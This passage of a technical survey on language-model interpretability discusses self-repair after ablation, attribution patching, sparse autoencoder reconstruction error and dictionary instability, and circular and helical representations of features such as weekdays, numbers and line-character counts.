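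Removing a component is a larger change, and later layers often compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model complete factual statements, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the answer's logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution to it, even though later layers had also lost an input. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its own contribution after the ablation, and some MLPs that had been lowering the same logit lowered it less.

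In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended this work to single attention heads and general text, in several models. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose when they removed a head that had contributed positively to it.

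Some of the compensation for removing a head comes from the final normalization alone, the same step that makes direct logit attribution mispredict the effect of the removal. Removing a head usually shrinks the normalization's divisor, which enlarges the other contributions to the logit. If the logit is 15 and the divisor shrinks by 2%, those contributions grow by about 0.3 in total, which cancels more than half the loss of a head worth 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

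Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 as a result. Removing the head also leaves the neuron with nothing to erase, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This kind of self-repair is compatible with linear propagation, because if the neuron always subtracts 70% of what the head writes, its output is a linear function of the head's output.

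Something similar happens in ordinary runs, with nothing removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, so the response to this change was close to linear over a single layer.

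Backup components are harder to reconcile with linearity. Suppose either of two heads can supply a name, and the second writes it only if the first hasn't. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both loses the name. No linear function behaves like this, and importance scores from removing one head at a time would miss both heads. Rushing and Nanda discuss such heads in a task where GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the correct name out of two. When researchers remove the heads that normally supply the name, others take over.

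Ablation itself may cause some of this behaviour, because it creates internal states that no text would produce. Replacing a head's output with zeros changes the length of the residual stream vector more than other kinds of ablation do, so Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization.

### Estimating effects from one derivative

Testing components one at a time takes a separate run for each. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If a component has activation $n$ on one prompt and $n'$ on another, the estimated effect on the output measure $M$ of replacing $n$ with $n'$ is

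$$\hat\Delta = (n' - n) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial n} .$$

This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives. It is exact if the output responds linearly to each component.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared attribution patching's estimates with true effects in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. The method found the most important components with less compute than every alternative they tried, and did only somewhat worse on two unrelated prompts than on carefully matched ones. They also identified two ways it overlooks important components.

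Derivatives can badly underestimate the effect of a change when attention is saturated. If a token's attention score is 6 above that of its only rival, the token receives 99.75% of the attention, and the slope of its share with respect to its score is only 0.0025. If substituting values from another prompt makes the two scores equal, the token's share falls by about 50 percentage points, but the derivative predicts a fall of only 1.5. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention pattern exactly and using derivatives only for the rest of the network.

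The second problem is that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. If a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1, but overestimating the indirect part by 10% changes the estimate to 0.1. Erasing neurons cause this kind of cancellation. The remedy is to repeat the estimate, setting the derivatives through a different layer to zero each time to disrupt the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the results.

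In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error and tried to reduce it with second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. They also split the change into five steps and applied the correction at each. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction | Correction in five steps |
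|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia 410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Pythia 410M, recalling facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

In the name task on GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by true effect, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The second-order correction raised it to 12th. For Pythia 410M on the same task, the single correction overshot and made the estimates worse.

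Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how later parts of the network respond. The curvature of a neuron's activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature behind the error (a correlation of 0.04). This doesn't contradict the finding about saturated attention, since they studied the outputs of heads, not the queries and keys that determine attention. The errors on factual recall are harder to explain. With enough steps, the correction should converge on the true effect, so an error that hardly falls after five steps may mean that the output changes abruptly between two steps.

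### Derivatives on a plateau

Plateaus ought to be a serious problem for every method that relies on derivatives. In the example with three S-shaped layers, the slope at 0.1 is about 0.001, although the average slope from 0 to 1 is 1. A derivative taken at 0.1 would predict almost no effect from a change that switches the output completely.

Attribution patching is less affected by plateaus because it usually changes one head or neuron, a small part of the residual stream, whereas the plateau experiments replace or rotate the whole vector. Kramár and colleagues note that the estimates may be worse for full layers or entire residual streams. Researchers also need only a ranking from the method. If damping shrinks every effect by a similar factor, the ranking stays the same, and researchers can measure the top candidates exactly.

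The response also varies somewhat within a flat stretch. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that, at every angle, the wealth and gender directions in Gemma 2 9B produced a larger response than random directions on at least 63% of the texts. Derivatives can therefore indicate which directions matter even where they greatly understate how much those directions matter.

Plateaus are sharpest when the change is made early and many layers follow. This fits the Jacobian lens's readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are noisy in the first third of the model and better later. Averaging Jacobians over prompts may also help. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the MLPs' Jacobians grow sharply at the boundary between two plateaus, so an average over activations that include some near boundaries would include effects that a typical single Jacobian misses. But real activations seem to sit mostly inside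 plateaus, so the average would still be too small. Hernandez and colleagues had to scale up their averaged Jacobians, and damping by the MLPs could be another reason for this, besides normalization.

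## Sparse autoencoders and the part they leave unexplained

Linear encoding is a claim about activations themselves, while perturbation experiments test how a model responds when someone changes them. Researchers can test the claim by training a sparse autoencoder to approximate activations as sums of directions, without naming the features first. The part of each activation that the sum leaves out is also evidence, but it is hard to interpret.

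### Encoder, dictionary and penalty

An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list of numbers $f$, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat x$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad x = \hat x + e .$$

The directions $d_i$ form the dictionary, and $e$ is the error. Researchers often call the entries of $f$ latents, to distinguish them from the features the model itself may represent. There are far more latents than dimensions in the activation. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents for Google's Gemma 3 models.

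The only nonlinear step is $\sigma$, in the encoder. The decoder adds up directions, so the autoencoder can express only what linear encoding allows, but the encoder determines which directions are present with a nonlinear rule. The rule has to be nonlinear because linear readings of features in superposition contain interference. *Gemma Scope 2* uses JumpReLU, which sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Another common choice, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest values.

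With more directions than dimensions, some combination will reproduce almost any vector, so a good reconstruction means little unless it uses few latents. Training therefore minimizes

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_0 ,$$

where $\|f\|_0$ is the number of active latents. (TopK fixes this number instead of penalizing it.) The *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries aim for between 10 and 150 per token. The first autoencoders for language models, in 2023, penalized the sum of the latents' values instead, which made the reconstructions systematically too small.

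### How much they reconstruct

Researchers usually report the share of variance left unexplained (1 − R²) and how much the model's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Delisle and Tan measured both in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for TopK autoencoders that had 64 active latents and were trained on the middle layers of several models.

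| Model | Variance unexplained | Unexplained outside the largest direction | Perplexity increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.4% | 14% | 8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.3% | 28% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 26% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.04% | 33% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.7% | 22% | 8% |

The first two columns differ so much because a few tokens have enormous activations, all in nearly the same direction. In Qwen that direction accounts for 99.89% of the variance. An autoencoder that captures that variance almost perfectly but misses a third of the rest still explains 99.96% of the total. The same effect inflated the linear fits to GPT-2's layers.

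Larger dictionaries still leave a substantial error. One with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, using about 110 at a time, left 23% of the variance outside the largest direction unexplained. Tokens with extreme activations can also make a dictionary look far worse than it is. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) left such tokens out when training its dictionaries for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. When Delisle and Tan tested one of these dictionaries on all tokens, it did worse than always predicting the average activation. Excluding 0.8% of the tokens reduced the unexplained variance to 24%.

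To judge whether the autoencoders explain enough to support linear encoding, we can compare them with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Delisle and Tan chose the best 64 components separately for each token. These left 36% of the variance outside the largest direction unexplained in GPT-2 and 64% in Pythia 6.9B, while the autoencoders left 14% and 28%. The autoencoders did better partly because they had more directions to choose from. Still, a fixed dictionary describes most of an activation with a few dozen directions, as expected under the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis.

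Many papers instead report "loss recovered", which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines as

$$\frac{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{loss with reconstruction}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{original loss}} .$$

This measure is lenient because replacing an activation with zeros nearly destroys the model's ability to predict text. If the loss is 3.0 originally, 13.0 with zeros and 3.3 with the reconstruction, the score is 97%, even though the reconstruction raises perplexity by 35%.

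### Whether the error is worse than noise

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared sparse autoencoders' reconstructions of GPT-2 activations with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The errors therefore seemed to fall in directions that had an unusually large effect on the model's output.

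Lee and Heimersheim argued that random directions were a poor baseline, since real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They instead moved each activation in the direction of the difference between two unrelated activations, either real ones or artificial ones with the same covariance. This generally changed GPT-2's predictions about as much as the autoencoder's error did. The two effects were nearly equal at the seventh layer, but how they compared varied considerably between layers.

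So the error is no longer abnormal on average, but it isn't harmless. If features are encoded linearly, the difference between two activations is a combination of feature directions. An error that disturbs the model about as much as such a difference probably contains information the model uses.

End-to-end autoencoders learn to preserve the model's predictions, either alongside the activation or instead of it. Lee and Heimersheim note that these autoencoders' reconstructions tend to lie far from the original activations but change the model's output little. This approach may be preferable for studying one behaviour, but it provides weaker evidence that the whole activation is a sum of directions.

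### Predictable and unpredictable error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how much of the error $e$ a linear map could predict from the original activation $x$. Using autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted the map on 150,000 tokens and tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, typically about half. A linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

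Missing features would produce predictable error. If the model stores a feature along a direction perpendicular to all the others and the dictionary lacks it, the error is that feature's contribution to $x$, which a matrix can extract exactly.

The encoder alone can create error that is not linearly predictable, even when every feature is linear. In the earlier triangle of features $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, a ReLU encoder recovers a single active feature exactly but gives two active features only half their true strength. When features 1 and 2 are both active, their sum is $-u_3$, and the autoencoder reconstructs only half of it. No matrix can predict this error from the input, because the error for $u_3$ is zero, and a matrix that gives zero for $u_3$ must also give zero for $-u_3$.

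Larger dictionaries mainly reduce the predictable part of the error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, with the number of active latents fixed, the unpredictable part remained a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as the dictionaries grew. It fell when more latents were allowed to be active, and in other layers it also fell somewhat with dictionary size. Engels and colleagues extrapolated the middle-layer trend and concluded that some predictable error would remain even in very large dictionaries. This remaining error could be dense information that no small set of directions captures.

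To investigate the unpredictable part, they built artificial activations from known dictionary directions and added noise. Noise in the activations mostly increased their estimate of dense information (a correlation of 0.98), while noise in the reconstructions mostly increased the unpredictable error (0.90). They therefore suspect that the autoencoder itself introduces much of the unpredictable part because its directions or strengths are slightly wrong. Nonlinear functions of features are another possibility.

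Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a search for the best combination of latents. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the unpredictable part hardly changed, which is some evidence that the encoder is not the only source of error. Wrong directions in the dictionary could still account for the unpredictable part, since the search could not change them.

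The predictable and unpredictable parts differ less than their names suggest. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each, 59% of the variance in the unpredictable part and 54% in the predictable part remained unexplained. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. A constant floor is therefore a real limit on current autoencoders, but it doesn't measure how much the model encodes nonlinearly. McDougall and colleagues still list finding "truly nonlinear features" in the error as an open problem.

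### Splitting and absorption

A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the dictionary contains the model's own directions. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. For example, a latent for animals might split into separate latents for dogs, cats and horses. Both descriptions can be accurate, and we can't tell from the reconstruction error which level of detail the model uses.

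In absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. Suppose the model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1). Text about dogs then gives (1, 1), and text about other animals gives (1, 0).

| Dictionary | Text about other animals | Text about dogs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 active latent | 2 active latents |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 active latent | 1 active latent |

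Both dictionaries reconstruct everything exactly, but the sparsity penalty favours the second, which represents the model incorrectly. Its "animal" latent does not activate on text about dogs, because its "dog" direction already includes the animal direction. Anyone who used the "animal" latent to detect animals would miss every dog.

Tests of absorption need a feature whose true value is known, such as the first letter of a word. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a results page for one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, reports an average absorption score of 0.08 on a first-letter test, with each letter spread over an average of 1.16 latents. Both figures are low, but first letters are a simple case.

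Newer designs try to preserve general latents. Matryoshka training, which *Gemma Scope 2* uses, requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest. *Tree SAE* (2026) explicitly builds a hierarchy of latents. McDougall and colleagues also leave open whether Matryoshka dictionaries resolve feature splitting.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

If a dictionary recovered the model's own directions, training it again from a different random start should give the same result. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as shared if the second dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In most models, only about half the latents met this standard.

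The latents that seemed most important were much less likely than random ones to have a counterpart in another run. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In five models, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50.

The enormous activations explain most of this. An autoencoder can reconstruct a strong signal along (1, 0) with one latent in that direction, or with two along (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose second coordinates cancel. TopK does not favor the single latent as long as there are latents to spare. Removing one of the pair then leaves the other's second coordinate uncancelled. In four models, removing only the part of a latent outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% as much harm as removing the whole latent.

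A small change to training can make the top latents reproducible. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the latents' values in GPT-2, the shared portion of the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, while the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Very different dictionaries can therefore fit the same activations about equally well. Setting the dominant direction aside before training also raised the shared portion of the top 50, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models, but the shared portion of whole dictionaries remained between 44% and 68%.

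This doesn't make the directions arbitrary, since the plateau experiments of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim distinguish them from random ones. Delisle and Tan also cite evidence that the subspaces spanned by groups of latents recur more reliably than individual latents do. Some of those groups trace shapes such as circles, and for these the subspace may be the more natural unit.

### Adding interactions between features

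If part of the error comes from combinations of features, a decoder that only adds directions will miss it. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, gives the example of "surprise", which suggests joy alongside "birthday" and anxiety alongside "diagnosis". Claflin's model adds a linear correction and a nonlinear one to an ordinary autoencoder. The nonlinear correction starts from products of latents,

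$$\sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\,(v_i \odot v_j),$$

where each $v_i$ is a learned vector and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A pair contributes only when both of its latents are active.

Claflin tested this on one layer of OpenLLaMA 3B. Training all the parts together reduced the reconstruction error by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162, and roughly halved the disturbance to the model's next-token probabilities. But most of the gain came from the linear correction, which reduced that disturbance by 50.9% on its own. The nonlinear correction reduced it by 8.6%, and the two together reduced it by 51.9%. In an earlier version, which trained the corrections on the error of an already trained autoencoder, the linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction.

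The linear part is not evidence of interactions, because if it receives the same latents as the decoder, the two matrices add up to a single matrix and an ordinary decoder could do the same job. The baseline may also have been poor, since Claflin also reports an ordinary autoencoder with an error of 0.136, lower than the combined model's 0.162, although the settings may have differed. The products seem to have reduced the error a little in one layer of one model, but the experiment doesn't show that they would still help a better-trained autoencoder.

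Interactions may instead occur in the computation between activations. A transcoder uses a sparse set of latents to predict an MLP's output from its input, so the nonlinear step in its encoder replaces the MLP's. McDougall and colleagues found that adding a direct affine path from input to output improved these predictions, which fits the earlier finding that many MLPs are partly linear. With this path, a transcoder can separate the linear part of an MLP from the rest. An autoencoder trained on a single activation can't show how the model computed that activation.

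## Features that form circles, helices and curves

Some groups of autoencoder latents together trace a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used such groups to argue that a feature like the day of the week can need a plane instead of a single direction. This contradicts part of the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. People usually take the hypothesis to mean both that every feature has a single direction and that the residual stream is a sum of features. Engels and colleagues reject the first claim but keep the second.

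### Features that don't split

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, so a definition of a multi-dimensional feature has to exclude planes that only combine two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of a place could be independent. If every breed of dog has its own direction, "breed of dog" splits into parts that are never active together. A circle cannot be split in either way. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a horizontal coordinate of 0, its vertical coordinate must be 1 or −1, so each coordinate carries information about the other, and this remains true however the axes are rotated.

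Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature comes to splitting. They looked for the rotation that left the least shared information between the two coordinates, and for the projection that brought the most points close to zero. For weekdays in GPT-2 Small, at least 0.95 bits of shared information remained, and no projection they found brought more than 47.5% of the points close to zero.

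To search for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped autoencoder latents with similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles, with the days, months and years in the right order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a score that combined the two measures. Combining the measures differently ranked months 105th, so the score can help narrow the search, but it can't settle which features are irreducible. The researchers also found circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, but they don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

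### Three days after Saturday

A circle makes calendar arithmetic simple. Place the seven days at equal angles, 51.4° apart:

| Day | Coordinates | Day | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | | |

Adding three days means rotating by 154.3°, which is multiplication by a fixed matrix:

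$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.90 & -0.43 \\ 0.43 & -0.90 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.22 \\ -0.97 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.62 \\ 0.78 \end{pmatrix}$$

Saturday becomes Tuesday, and the same matrix works for the other six days.

If the days of the week lie along a single direction, no linear or affine map can move each day to the next. Applying the map seven times must return every day to where it started. On a line, an affine map sends $x$ to $ax + b$. If $a = 1$, the points shift and never come back. If $a = -1$, they return after two steps, not seven. With any other $a$, the distances between them grow or shrink, so they can't all return. The model would need a nonlinear step to get from Sunday back to Monday.

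There is also no steering vector for "one day later", in any number of dimensions, because adding the same nonzero vector seven times never leads back to the start. On the circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), almost the opposite direction.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use their circular features, with prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is".

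| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does about as well as guessing, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

For Llama and Mistral, a fitted linear probe mapped the residual stream at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. Moving that point to another day and setting everything outside the circle's plane to its average changed the answer in early layers almost as much as copying in the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. It usually had more effect than copying in the top five principal components. The circle is therefore nearly sufficient for the task, although the models may also represent the day in other forms that the averaging would have removed.

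They also tested points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, at up to twice the usual radius. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

A probe fitted directly to layer 8 of Mistral worked well at that layer but had no effect at layer 6. A probe restricted to the plane from the layer 8 autoencoder was slightly weaker at layer 8 but still worked at layer 6. The plane seems to keep its meaning across nearby layers, and an ordinary probe can miss it by fitting details specific to one layer.

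### A helix for addition

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a line would seem to be enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B combine a line with circles. They describe the stream at a number $a$ as a matrix $C$ times

$$B(a) = \Big[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \dots\Big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

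A line combined with one circle forms a helix, and here four circles are combined with the same line. A number's position on the circle with period 10 gives its last digit. Whole numbers fall on only two points of the circle with period 2, so evenness is an ordinary one-dimensional feature.

The circles may make addition more precise. If the line shows only that a number is from 59 to 67, and the period-10 circle shows that it ends in 7, the number must be 67. In preliminary tests, Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated that GPT-J would be considerably less accurate if it added using only the line, because the line is noisy.

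To test for a causal effect, they ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the residual stream at that number with a vector built from the helix for the right one. The table compares how much this and other replacements raised the logit of the right answer at the best layer.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
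| $a + b$ | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix recovers most of the effect of the whole vector and does better than the same number of principal components. A polynomial with as many terms does much worse, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no causal effect. But principal components do better than the helix for division, multiplication and solving for $x$, which suggests the models' representation of numbers has structure that the helix misses.

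Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating, like the hand of a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a + b$, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Rotating by a fixed amount is linear, but here the amount depends on the other number:

$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

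The right-hand side multiplies values from the two helices, which no linear map can do. If this account is right, GPT-J stores each number as a sum of simple parts but needs nonlinear MLPs to add two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the multiplication itself, and the helix for $a + b$ had less causal effect in Llama than in GPT-J.

### Counting the characters in a line

A model that continues text with a fixed line width has to predict when a line is full, even though it reads tokens rather than characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

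When researchers averaged the residual stream for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe could still read the count with an R² of 0.985 because the count rises steadily along one direction. The probe doesn't capture the curve's bends, so its high R² doesn't show that the model stores the count along a line.

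The curve affects the model's line-break predictions. Removing its subspace at an early layer greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a 42-character line, replacing the average vector for the true count with the average for other counts, only within the six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line.

The extra dimensions let an attention head detect when the character count is a given distance from the line width. A head compares two positions by applying a linear map to each and taking the dot product. If the model stored the count $i$ and the line width $k$ as single numbers, the dot product would be proportional to $ik$, which has no peak where the two nearly match. If they are instead points on a circle, at angles proportional to $i$ and $k$, a head can rotate one of them by an offset $\delta$, and the dot product becomes $\cos(k - i - \delta)$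 in units of angle. This peaks when $k - i = \delta$, which means that $\delta$ characters remain on the line. Haiku has heads that align the two curves in this way, each with its own offset, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

Curvature also helps with precision. Spacing 150 counts evenly along a line would require some very long vectors, and normalization would squeeze the longest ones together. A curve can keep the counts apart using vectors of similar length.

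Several heads can produce a curve by adding together writes that are each nearly straight. Each of the important heads in the first layer writes almost along one direction, so none of them writes the whole curve. Suppose one head writes more and more of (1, 0) until the count reaches 50, and another then starts to write (0, 1). The sum of their writes changes direction at 50. Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers predicted it with an R² of 0.97.

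To make the final decision of whether the next word fits on the line, the model uses a simpler layout. The number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary in three dimensions ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

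Sparse autoencoders split the same curve among several latents. In Haiku, ten latents each respond to a limited range of counts, and two are usually active at once. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar hill-shaped responses in open models. Someone who saw only the list of latents could easily miss that they all track the same quantity.

### Where the curves come from

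*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests that models represent a feature as a curve through extra dimensions because this lets later layers read more functions of it linearly. If a layer stores only $z$, a linear reading can only rise or fall steadily with $z$, but if the layer stores $(1, z, z^2)$, a linear reading can compute $z - z^2$, which peaks at $z = 1/2$.

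They also explain what distance along such a curve could mean. Suppose the cosine similarity of two unit vectors is $g(d^2)$ when their values are a small distance $d$ apart. The squared distance between the vectors is then

$$2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2,$$

so each small step along the curve is proportional to the step in the feature's value. Adding up the steps makes length along the curve proportional to distance between values, even though straight-line distance may not be.

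GPT-2 Small's representations of years were in almost perfect chronological order, but recent years were farther apart than early ones. Modell and colleagues therefore replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. Distances between years on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve of representations. They tried this scale after an evenly spaced one had failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, an ordinary yearly cycle gave a correlation of 0.97. The fit for colours was worse. None of these tests changed an activation, so they describe the curves but don't show that a model uses them.

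Another explanation, from *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), is that the shapes come from symmetry in word use in the training text. Such symmetry could explain why weekdays form a circle. If the similarity between two weekdays depends only on how many days apart they are, the principal components of the seven vectors are sine and cosine waves around the week. A sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle per week place the days in order on a circle. Waves with more cycles add the kind of ripple that Gurnee and colleagues saw in Haiku.

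### A plane can still be linear

Chris Olah's *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?* (2024), a reply to an earlier version of the work on circles, argues that a linear feature can have more than one dimension. Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, acknowledges that its definition mixed up two ideas. Olah thinks the important one is that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes the feature's intensity but not its meaning. A circle can satisfy both conditions. The vector for Monday can add to a vector for French, and a longer Monday vector still means Monday. Engels and colleagues accept this, and call their circles nonlinear only in the sense that they need more than one dimension.

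If the reply is right, much of the existing evidence also still holds. Each point on the circle has a fixed direction from the centre, so a probe for Monday or a steering vector towards Monday can work as before. Olah thinks most interpretability research could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, whereas if addition or scaling failed, the field would have to go "back to the drawing board".

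But addition works for combining different features, not different values of one feature. In the coordinates above, Monday plus Wednesday is (0.78, 0.97), which points in exactly the same direction as Tuesday and is 25% longer than the vector for a single day. The vectors for all seven days add up to zero. If a text mentions both Monday and Wednesday, the model can't store both by adding them in this plane, but it could if each day had a separate direction.

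Scaling a vector can also change the value it represents. If a model stores a number as its position along a line, doubling the vector for 40 gives 80, not a stronger 40. An extra coordinate for intensity fixes this, since (1, 40) and (2, 80) lie on the same ray and so represent the same number at different intensities. GPT-2's calendar features have such a coordinate, which makes their overall shape closer to a cone than a circle.

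The broader definition is also easier to satisfy. Any seven points fit in a space of at most seven dimensions, so placing a feature in some subspace explains little unless the subspace is small and stays the same for new inputs. Even then, the subspace doesn't determine how to get from one value to another.

### Steering along the curve

A straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether this matters in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 successive points in turn, along either the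 curve or a straight line.

The model's answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the curve, but along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. The researchers measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without intervention. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the output change naturally and checking how well the original curve fitted the path they found.

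| Task | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line | Fit of found path to curve (R²) | Fit of straight line to curve (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The comparison in the first two columns favours the curve by design, because the curve passes through the average activation for Tuesday while the straight line uses only the two endpoints. The model's answer of "Tuesday" at that point on the curve is therefore unsurprising. The reverse test is better evidence because it starts from the outputs, though its fit for ages is modest. Both paths end at the same point, so neither result is a problem for someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday.

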